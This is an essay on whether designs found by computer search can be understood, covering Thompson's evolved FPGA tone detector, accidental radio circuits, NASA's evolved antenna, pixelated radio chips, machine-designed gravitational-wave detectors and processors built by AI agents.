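### Changing goals and costly connections

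Computer searches tend to produce fewer modules than nature does. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) note in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* that simulated evolution towards a constant goal usually produces networks without modules. Even a network that starts out modular quickly picks up connections that raise its score and blur the boundaries between its parts. Flint predicted much the same for training.

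Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, reversed the effect by changing the goal every 20 generations while building each new goal from the same smaller tasks. A network might have to report whether an image has an object on both sides, and then, 20 generations later, whether it has one on either side. Both goals require the network to examine each side separately. Networks that evolved this way had a module for each smaller task, so a change of goal required only a little rewiring between the modules. These networks also reached a good score faster than networks with a fixed goal.

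It is less clear how far this explains the modules in living things. Parter and colleagues reported that bacteria from more variable habitats have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) disputes the connection. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets and found no increase in modularity under any combination of settings. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes that modules can arise without fluctuating goals, when the same genes must produce a new pattern of activity in one part of the body while preserving an old pattern elsewhere.

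Clune and colleagues kept the goal constant and instead varied whether the search penalized connections. In half of their 100 main runs, the search selected networks only for performance. In the other half, it also favoured networks with shorter and fewer connections, although this second objective affected selection only a quarter of the time.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
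|---|---|---|
| Typical share of images answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which left and right inputs fell into separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. A second objective made of random numbers did not have the same effect as a penalty on connections, so the penalty itself seems to be responsible. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that the penalty also leads to modules within modules, which did not evolve without it even when the task had that structure.

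Clune and colleagues also looked for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect scores throughout the range, both tangled and modular. This result is more relevant than the count of bits because it concerns designs that work. If only performance counts, a search can settle on a tangled network without performing any worse. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, so even slight pressure to reduce that cost pushed the search towards them.

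So Flint was too quick to infer that a search that doesn't select for comprehensibility will produce an unwieldy artifact. A search may select for something else that also produces modules, and engineers can add such a criterion on purpose. Still, these networks had at most 23 nodes, and in 44 per cent of the runs with a connection cost, the modules did not match the two sides of the image. Clune and colleagues' claim that modular networks are easier to understand is plausible, but they did not test it on people.

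### Because of the explanation or because of the test

One of Flint's readers argued that modules help a search because they let it change one part without upsetting the rest. The quick adaptation in the table supports this. In his reply in *Search versus design*, Flint accepted that searches can produce modules but said that modules are only part of what makes a thing comprehensible. People also need an account of what the parts do. Trees are modular in many ways, and biologists are still working out how they function after centuries of study.

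Paul Christiano, who argued with Wentworth about air conditioners, asked instead whether an artifact works because of the explanation or because of the evaluation. A shed stands because its builder reasoned correctly about the timber, and it might well have fallen if the reasoning had been wrong. A trained sorting network works because the computer kept the changes that improved its score, regardless of what anyone believed about its insides. Christiano added that most artifacts are a mixture, since engineers design a thing, test it and try again.

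In a search, a failed test only lowers a score. Flint thought that testing plays a different role in design. While writing his cloud program, he got an error that normally means the user lacks permission, and he spent some time trying to fix the login. Then he found that the server gives the same error for a project that doesn't exist yet. Because of the failed test, he corrected his understanding of the server as well as his code.

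The distinction matters most for proposals to have a computer search for an artifact and its explanation together. Christiano warned that the explanation still wouldn't be the reason the artifact worked, and that this might be just as bad for safety. The search would keep explanations that people scored highly, which might include some that were merely convincing. Flint agreed that such a search couldn't determine whether an explanation was faithful. Someone would have to check it against the artifact, although checking an explanation is often easier than finding one.

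## Circuits made by artificial evolution

The best-known machine-designed device that people say nobody understands is a small circuit that distinguishes a low tone from a high one. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved it in 1996. It is the tone detector whose 1,800 bits were used above to count the possible designs. In 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained much, but not all, of how it works.

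### A hundred cells and no clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that becomes a different circuit when its user loads different bits into its memory. His chip, made by Xilinx, had 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each cell can act as a simple logic gate and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Thompson limited the search to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with 18 bits per cell to set what it computes and where its signals come from and go to. No combination of bits can damage this chip, so the computer could try any of them.

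In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson's circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. (A square wave alternates between a high and a low voltage.) The output had to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, or with the resistors and capacitors that engineers normally use for timing, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not tell the tones apart.

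The search started with 50 random strings of bits. To score a string, the computer loaded it into the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

| k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

where k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal constants. The bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so either tone could be the one that gives 5 volts.

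A circuit that only copies its input to its output is useless and should score zero under this objective, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. But with both constants set to 1, small measurement effects gave such circuits a few points, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted the constants until these circuits scored zero. His earlier experiments had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and they failed. He thought this was because a search like this needs a score that rises with very small improvements.

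The best string of each generation survived unchanged. The other 49 strings in the next generation were offspring of the higher-ranked strings, usually a mixture of two parents, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. Each test took five seconds, so testing 50 strings in each of 5,000 generations would take about two weeks. Thompson reports that the whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

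He kept an oscilloscope on the output and recorded what the best circuit did at various stages:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V | Roughly a copy of the input |
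| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

Rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100, after which nothing visible changed. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

By generation 1,100, the search had produced a circuit that did half the task almost perfectly, but subsequent circuits lost that ability and later ones swapped which tone produced the high output. Thompson writes that some of the intermediate waveforms would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer." A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, and it behaves as a gate only if the designer follows certain rules about when signals may loop back. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the search could use the transistors in any way that raised the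 score.

### Cells that lead nowhere

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit affected its output. He traced every path that could lead to the output and discarded everything that was not on one of them, leaving about half of the cells and wires.

Next Thompson had a program pick a cell at random, hold its output at a constant 0 or 1 (he called this clamping), and measure the score again. If the score dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp on and picked another. This worked for most of the circuit, but some cells in the top left corner had so little effect individually that the program clamped them all, which made the circuit noticeably worse. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope himself for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

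In the end 32 cells mattered. A few of them, which Thompson shaded grey in the diagram, were a surprise. He had already ruled them out because no path led from their outputs to the output of the circuit. Clamping most of the grey cells did only slight harm, such as an unwanted pulse or a short delay, but clamping one near the bottom right corner degraded the circuit severely. The result that cell computed did not go to any other cell, though two other signals passed through it. Thompson guessed that the grey cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

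He also tested the circuit outside the conditions of the search. During the search the chip had been at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. He heated it to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In both cases the output for one of the two tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. When he loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution produced a perfect circuit again.

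### Timing a pulse while standing still

Thompson and Layzell had a practical reason to go further in 1999. A system with feedback loops can behave well for a long time and then suddenly change with no outside cause, and a search that tests each candidate for five seconds would miss the change.

The circuit performed worse when loaded into a second chip of the same model, and changing the temperature shifted the frequencies it could tell apart. An ordinary digital circuit usually works unchanged until it gets too hot or too cold, then fails abruptly. So this circuit evidently depended on physical details that digital designers ignore.

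Even so, the output was always clearly high or clearly low, which suggested that part of the circuit might still make sense as logic. Thompson and Layzell therefore drew it as though every cell were an ordinary gate, and divided the drawing into three parts, A, B and C. It contained several feedback loops. It also contained gates such as AND, which gives 0 whenever either input is 0. While one input of an AND gate in a loop stays at 0, a signal going round the loop can't pass through the gate. Thompson and Layzell found that whenever the incoming wave is high, gates of this kind block every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, both parts settle to fixed values and stay there until the wave goes low.

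That left part C, which produces the output. While A and B are fixed, C feeds its output back to itself and holds it constant.

They then fed in single pulses instead of continuous tones. The high half of a 1 kHz wave lasts 500 microseconds, and that of a 10 kHz wave lasts 50 microseconds. After one short pulse the output went high, and after one long pulse it went low. The output settled at the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

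The circuit's gates all came to rest at the start of the pulse, yet its response when the pulse ended depended on how long the pulse had lasted. This was very odd, because most timers have something going on during the time they measure, such as a pendulum swinging or a counter counting.

Thompson and Layzell doubted this themselves and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while it was working, and none changed. In case very brief blips were circulating unseen, they built a detector for them from two of the chip's cells, and it found none.

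Attempts to reproduce the circuit elsewhere failed. Researchers varied the delays and stray capacitances in a computer simulation, but it never distinguished the tones. The simulation did confirm that the gates settle within a few tens of nanoseconds. A copy made from separate small chips, with similar relative delays, didn't work either.

The most useful clue came from the circuit's ancestors, which Thompson and Layzell traced back to the first one that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the length of the pulse. Its immediate parent always oscillated at the slower rate. Yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use.

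In the final circuit, part A does something similar. When the pulse ends and the loops open, A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, and the difference shows in the first 100 nanoseconds. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady high or low output, which C then holds while the rest of the circuit keeps oscillating. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this stage in simulation and found that it depends on the exact delays along the connections from A to B and C. All the grey cells lie on or next to those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

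They could not explain why A starts differently after a long pulse than after a short one. They ruled out activity in the gates, interference between fast oscillations, gates caught halfway between 0 and 1, and the chip warming itself. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Despite this gap, they judged long-term misbehaviour highly unlikely. The incoming wave resets all the gates to the same fixed state at least a thousand times a second, so an irregularity in the oscillations cannot build up over hours or weeks. This argument seems right for the gates. It is less conclusive for whatever stores the length of the pulse, which is the only thing the reset leaves free to change, and it doesn't cover the ageing of the chip. But it resolves their original worry, which a five-second test could not have done.

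### The popular version

Retellings tend to dwell on the mystery. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), for instance, correctly reports that apparently unnecessary parts turned out to be essential, but according to the 1999 analysis, those parts have a role in fine-tuning delays.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, wrongly describes the circuit as working only at the specific temperature of the laboratory. Thompson measured perfect behaviour over a range of 10 degrees and minor errors some way beyond it. The paper's explanation is also out of date. It attributes the result to a subtle electromagnetic coupling, which was one of Thompson's two early guesses about the grey cells. Coupling may well be how a cell affects the delay in a neighbouring wire, but it doesn't explain how the circuit measures time.

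Two people worked out what each main part of the circuit does, but there was one physical effect that they could locate and not identify. This mostly answers the first section's question about what each part does. They could only partly answer its question about prediction, because they could foresee that the circuit would stay stable but not how well it would work on the next chip off the production line.

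### Later attempts

Nobody seems to have identified the missing effect since. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a later paper by Jon Bird and Layzell, still describes it only as "possibly parasitic capacitance", meaning stray capacitance.

Thompson and Layzell addressed the circuit's dependence on a single chip by evolving a second tone detector, reported in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Silva and Floriano (2009) describe the method in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of slides for a course at the University of São Paulo. The computer tested each candidate on four chips at once and counted only the worst score, so a trick that worked on just one chip did not improve the result. A clock was available, and the search determined whether each cell used it. The new circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature.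 According to the slides, nobody can explain exactly why it works. This second-hand remark by two students may be too strong, but a circuit can become more reliable without becoming easier to understand.

Repeating the original experiment became difficult because Xilinx stopped making the chip. Xilinx had also published what every configuration bit did, but manufacturers later kept this information secret. The work resumed after outsiders decoded the bits of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used it to evolve a circuit that produces pulses without a clock. On two other chips of the same model the circuit gave no output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the chip on which the circuit evolved to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until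 the output stopped, and it recovered when the chip cooled. For comparison, a simple oscillator that they had designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6 per cent of one another.

A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a tone detector evolved on the same Lattice model, in a deliberate repeat of Thompson's experiment. *Evolution in Materio* describes another detector, which uses the physics of a different material to separate 100 Hz from 5 kHz, though not every attempt to evolve one succeeded. These results make it unlikely that Thompson was just lucky. They can't show how his circuit kept time, because a different chip has different stray effects, and a search may come to rely on any of them.

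### A radio that nobody asked for

Layzell also built a board on which a computer could wire up loose components through a grid of electronic switches. He tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The score was the strength of the output plus a bonus for a steady frequency near the target. Even a noisy output earned points, because transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, and preliminary runs that rewarded only proper oscillation had produced no partial successes to improve.

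Bird and Layzell report that 10 of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency varied wildly. These circuits were picking up and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory rather than oscillating themselves. The waves were steady enough during each two-millisecond test for the circuits to score well.

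In this case the researchers found out how the circuits worked. A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. In a simple check, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close to one of these circuits and fell again if that person was earthed, as expected with such a sensitive input.

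The successful oscillators were much harder to explain. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected didn't oscillate. They suspected that the switches played an important part, but could measure only their inputs and outputs. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading such a circuit restarted it, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuit probably depended on some initial condition, such as a charge, that only this order produced.

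Bird and Layzell could explain the circuits that had failed at the task better than those that had succeeded. The failed circuits were accidental radios, which worked on a principle that engineers already knew. Once somebody had thought of that principle, waving a hand was enough to test it. Nobody had a comparable idea to test for the successful circuits, the oscillators.

### An antenna for a small satellite

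NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three satellites on 22 March 2006, each about half a metre across. They carried an antenna shaped roughly like a bent paper clip. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The computer tested candidate designs in a simulator instead of building them. Each design was a short list of instructions for constructing an antenna, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". The first version had four identical arms and, according to SpaceNews, took about 10 hours to evolve. While this antenna was going through its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, so the satellites also needed a usable signal straight above them.

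The team saw immediately that the old shape would not work, because four identical arms at right angles cancel one another's signal directly overhead. They switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been hard to manufacture accurately. The new score multiplied three penalties: for a poor electrical match with the radio, a weak signal in the directions that mattered, and an uneven signal around the satellite, which spins about 40 times a minute. Within a month they had a new antenna, and measurements in a test chamber confirmed that it met the requirements.

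A contractor had already designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. Each satellite carries two antennas, so Linden and colleagues compared pairs on a model of the satellite. Two conventional antennas were 38 per cent efficient, one of each kind was 80 per cent efficient, and two evolved ones were 93 per cent efficient. The evolved design took about three months of work, compared with five for the conventional one.

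Engineers understood some features of this antenna better than others. An engineer can foresee the dead spot above the four-armed version without calculating, so the design passed de Regt's test on that point. The decision to fly the antenna rested on a simulation and a chamber test, which do not explain why the final wire has its particular bends.

But the physics was not in doubt, because the simulator contained only the standard theory of how wires radiate. The search could not come to depend on a nearby soldering iron or a quirk of one piece of metal. Bird and Layzell consider this a limitation of simulation. They wanted searches to find new kinds of sensor, and a simulated circuit can respond only to influences that the programmer thought to include. But it is a considerable advantage for an engineer who needs the same antenna to work on three satellites.

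## Radio chips, optics and scientific instruments designed by machine

NASA's evolved antenna was a single bent wire. Researchers now use a similar combination of search and simulation to shape the metal on radio chips. The metal on a chip can take far more shapes than the wire could, and the selected designs look much less like anything an engineer would draw.

### A chip made of pixels

At the frequencies that 5G phones and car radars use, the shape of a piece of metal largely determines what it does to a signal. An engineer normally picks a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adjusts its dimensions. In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method in *Nature Communications* that needs no familiar starting shape. It is a form of inverse design, in which engineers state the behaviour they want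 and a computer finds a structure that produces it. The computer divides the layout into small square pixels, each either metal or bare, and searches for a pattern that works.

Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*, applied this approach to a simpler device, a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, went through four steps:

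1. They generated 100,000 random patterns on a grid of 13 by 13 pixels, simulated the electrical response of each, and turned these into 400,000 examples by rotating and mirroring them.
2. They trained a neural network on 90 per cent of the examples to predict the response from the pattern. It outputs 114 numbers, which describe how much of a signal gets through and how much bounces back at 19 frequencies. On the remaining examples its average error was 3.2 per cent.
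3. A genetic algorithm, a form of artificial evolution, used the network's predictions to look for a pattern close to the target.
4. They manufactured the chosen pattern and measured it.

The network in step 2 is a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation used in place of a slow physical simulation. The search needs one because there are 2¹⁶⁹ possible patterns, or about 7.5 × 10⁵⁰. The finished filter is about 12 millimetres across. It loses at most 8 per cent of the signal's power up to 7 GHz and lets through less than 1 per cent above 9.5 GHz, closely matching the simulation.

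The Princeton chips are more ambitious because they join such metal patterns to transistors. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the fabricated chips outperformed existing designs and took the computer hours to design, where people would have needed weeks. It adds that many of the generated designs did not work, and that Sengupta thinks human designers still have to correct the method's mistakes.

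The group has since automated more of the work. In *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, Jonathan Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2025) produced amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz by combining inverse design with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which choices score well. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million to develop such tools with industry. By June 2026 the whole process took about six minutes, according to TechNews' *普林斯頓大學用 AI 設計射頻晶片，數月流程壓縮至 6 分鐘* (2026).

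Reports differ on how well the chips perform. Toohey writes, in the article quoted in the first section, that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits. Electronics For You reports that the layouts matched the work of experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed it. Both may be true of different chips, but the second claim is safer as a general description of the method.

### "Humans cannot really understand them"

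Sengupta's best-known remark about the 2024 chips, as quoted in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, is "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." ZME Science dropped the word "really" and added that no one really knows why the chips work so well. By September 2026, the headline of Gautherie (2026) was *L'IA conçoit des puces que personne ne comprend, mais qui surpassent tout* ("AI designs chips that nobody understands, but that surpass everything").

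The chips do better than this on the first section's five questions. Engineers can use them. They can also predict how the chips will behave, because a simulator can apply the nineteenth-century theory of electromagnetic waves in metal to any pattern. They don't need a neural network for this. *Multiport Analytical Pixel Electromagnetic Simulator (MAPES)* (2025) describes a program that treats the pixels of a 16 by 16 grid as electrical loads and calculates the response by inverting a matrix. Its predictions for several filters agreed well with measurements. Thompson's tone detector was much harder to predict, since no simulation of it ever distinguished the tones.

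But a calculation only predicts how a pattern will behave. Someone who understands a spiral of wire can tell without calculating that adding a turn will increase its inductance (its opposition to changes in current), whereas nobody can tell in this way what adding a pixel to one of these patterns will do. This also affects how designers fix a layout that narrowly misses its target. With a pixel pattern, the obvious remedy is to run the search again.

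The main things missing are answers to the fourth question, what each part does, and the fifth, why this design beats others. The fifth has a general answer. *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits*, an abstract describing the group's method, points out that a search without a template has far more freedom and can find solutions that no template contains. If the possible pixel patterns include close copies of the familiar shapes, the best pattern should be at least about as good as the best familiar shape. This is a reason to expect good results from a thorough search, but it doesn't explain any particular pattern.

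According to Live Science, conventional wireless chips are also often too complex for a person to understand fully, so engineers improve them by trial and error and stay close to what has worked before. The contrast between human and machine design is therefore less stark than the headlines imply.

### Looking at the field

Zhou and colleagues at Chalmers then investigated how their filter works by moving a small probe over it in steps of half a pixel. The probe contains a crystal that changes the polarisation of light according to the strength of the electric field. The probe is mostly glass, so it hardly disturbs the circuit.

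At frequencies that the filter passes, the field followed a continuous metal path from input to output and looked like the field of an ordinary transmission line, a metal strip that guides a wave. Some of the pixels on this path touch only at their corners. A gap one pixel wide separates the path from the metal around it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this isolated metal slows the wave, which would shorten its wavelength and help such a small filter to work. At 8.2 GHz, where the filter starts to block the signal, standing waves appeared, much as in a conventional filter made of neighbouring strips. At 10 GHz the energy stayed near the input, and little reached the output.

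So the search seems to have arrived at something engineers already knew, without anyone having built it in. The parts with a recognisable function are a path, a gap and a border, each made of many pixels, so a single pixel may be the wrong unit to look for a function in.

The explanation is tentative, however. The paper often uses "may" and "likely", and concludes that the behaviour "somewhat" corresponds to that of conventional filters. Thompson disabled cells one at a time to find out which mattered. Zhou and colleagues report no such test, though it would be easy to use the simulator to fill in part of the gap and see whether the wave speeds up, as their account implies.

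Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes work by Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, with Hossein Hashemi. Chenna's program searches over as many as seven layers of metal at once, a harder problem than the single layer in the Princeton group's earlier work. It starts from a readable shape such as a spiral, flips a pixel at random, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change only if performance improves. It uses no neural network, because Chenna calculated that simulating enough training examples would take decades. A single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts, about as many as a grid of 1,076 pixels would allow.

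A commercial factory has made the chips, and one of the amplifiers achieved over 30 per cent power efficiency. Chenna said that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work." Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, said he couldn't explain why the computer's designs were better than his own. Hashemi's question is harder to answer, because measuring the fields in one of these amplifiers might show how it works without showing why he could not have designed one as good.

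### Smaller optics and stronger structures

Optical engineers use similar methods on chips that carry light instead of electric current. Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition* reports that researchers at Harvard and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light designed components about 500 times smaller than conventional ones. They made and tested three types. One separates light by wavelength, another separates it by beam shape, and the third reflects it.

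Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* credits an AI algorithm, while Optics & Photonics News' *Unlocking More Compact Photonic Components* describes iterative, gradient-based optimisation. Engineers also train neural networks this way, but the method doesn't require one. The press often uses "AI" for any search that produces a strange-looking design, and Gruet stresses that Chenna's chips are not "AI chips" either.

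In structural engineering, design algorithms determine where a part needs material. *New AI "copilot" helps engineers design better structures* (Winn, 2026) describes a system from MIT that shows an engineer regions of the structure for feedback while the design is in progress.

### Detectors that nobody has built

The most thoroughly explained designs in this group are for gravitational wave detectors that exist only in simulation. A gravitational wave stretches space very slightly in one direction and squeezes it in another. The American observatory LIGO detects this by sending laser light down two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms and comparing the light that comes back. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors.

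They first estimated how many arrangements there are. Take one laser, two light detectors, m mirrors and n beam splitters, which divide a beam in two. Each splitter can face either of two ways. The first can only go in the laser's beam, but every splitter adds two open paths, so the second has three possible places, the third has five, and so on. The mirrors can go anywhere on the resulting 3n + 1 stretches of path, and the detectors at any two of the 2n + 1 open ends. The number of arrangements is therefore

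2ⁿ × [1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1)] × C(3n + m, m) × C(2n + 1, 2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. (The paper prints 3n + 1 in the last factor, but its totals fit 2n + 1.) With three optical elements, there are 60 arrangements with one splitter, 840 with two and 2,520 with three, or 3,420 altogether. With five elements there are about 2.6 million, and with eight more than a billion. Each arrangement also has lengths, reflectivities and laser powers to set.

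A computer can improve a mirror's reflectivity in small steps, but it can't get from one arrangement of parts to another that way. Krenn and colleagues solved this with a grid of identical cells, each a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through is effectively absent, so changing the reflectivities also changes the arrangement. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 numbers to set. The program ran 1,000 searches in parallel, starting most often from the best designs so far, and used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

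The search scored each detector on its sensitivity at 100 frequencies and penalized designs that used more laser power than the optics could withstand. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer frequencies, the search produced detectors with narrow peaks of sensitivity at the tested frequencies. Layzell's accidental radios had also scored well without being useful.

For comparison, they took Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, and had a computer optimise more than 50 of its settings for each purpose. Any remaining advantage should then come from the new arrangement rather than better tuning.

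| Purpose | Frequencies | Largest gain over optimised Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

These are the gains at the most favourable frequency. Averaged over each design's frequency range, the supernova design is only 1.6 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager, and the neutron-star design is 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect sources 4.1 times as far away, and so covers about 69 times the volume of space.

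### Three designs explained

The paper usually gives 50 as the number of designs that beat the optimised Voyager, but its chart and its count by purpose both give 59. Krenn and colleagues examined several of these designs and explained three in detail. To simplify a design, a program first set each mirror to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if it hardly reduced sensitivity. This removed most of the lasers. The researchers then simplified what was left by hand.

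LIGO sends one laser beam through a central splitter into both arms. Most of the designs examined have an unusual layout in which separate lasers feed the two arms from the side and the splitter combines the light that comes out. The general-purpose design therefore needs two 36-watt lasers, where Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

The supernova design also contains a pair of 10-gram mirrors, light enough for the laser to move. Krenn and colleagues worked out that this movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the noise much less. They checked this by repeating the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move. The comparison showed how much of the signal was due to the movement, so they could explain the design's performance as well as measure it. Physicists had already used such "optical springs" with the standard LIGO arrangement, and the new design generalises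 the idea.

To make the neutron-star design simple enough to explain, Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity of the version the search had found, so they explained a relative of the winning design. With three of the 59 designs explained, it is hard to say whether the others would be as easy.

The comparison counted noise from the lasers and from quantum effects, but the simplified designs had far too much noise from heat in their mirror coatings. Krenn and colleagues reduced it by lengthening the shortest cavities to 5 metres. The general-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Nobody yet knows how well these detectors would tolerate small faults, which is a large part of the question about repair for a real instrument.

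### Processors designed by AI agents

A logic gate in a digital processor computes the same thing wherever it sits, as long as its signals arrive in time. Engineers have therefore let software place and wire the gates for decades, and they don't worry that one gate lies to the left of another for no particular reason. A radio chip's function can't be separated from its layout in this way, because the layout is a large part of the circuit.

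AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks using software tools) now also handle the earlier step of deciding what the gates should compute. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent from the company Verkor that turned a 219-word brief into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. They estimate that the processor is about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. The brief asked for a standard five-stage structure that fetches an instruction, decodes it, computes, accesses memory and stores the result. The agent wrote a plan of what each stage would do before building any of them, so the fourth question has a written answer.

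It could also answer the third question. According to the plan, the processor would discard the instruction it had already fetched whenever a program jumped to a new place. An early version of the circuit failed to do this. The agent compared a test run with a reference simulator, found that the processor had stored the wrong value in the wrong place, and traced the fault to the undiscarded instruction. The episode also shows that a clear plan can describe a circuit incorrectly, as this one did until the repair.

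Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a newer version of the agent took 80 hours to design an accelerator for language models with 5,129 arithmetic units. It also designed an encryption circuit whose 160 identical substitution blocks are visible in the layout. The agent built this circuit differently for two kinds of chip, and the agent's makers can explain why each version suits its chip. But it designed a very fast adder partly by trying many settings of the layout software and keeping the best, so some of the adder's speed is measured but not explained. Engineers may also know less about the accelerator's behaviour than the diagrams suggest, because limited computing power restricted the agent's tests with a complete language model to inputs of up to 64 tokens, or a few dozen words.

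People still make some of the large decisions. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person suggested directions, such as letting the processor execute instructions out of order, and approved the results, while agents did the detailed design and tested it on a physical board. *Redwood* (2026) describes an accelerator from the start-up Architect Labs. Two human architects wrote the specification, and an AI system produced all the lower levels of the design in under two weeks. A version runs on a reprogrammable chip, though Jon Peddie Research's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* calls the project a prototype. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing agents took five weeks to go from an empty folder to a design submitted for manufacture.

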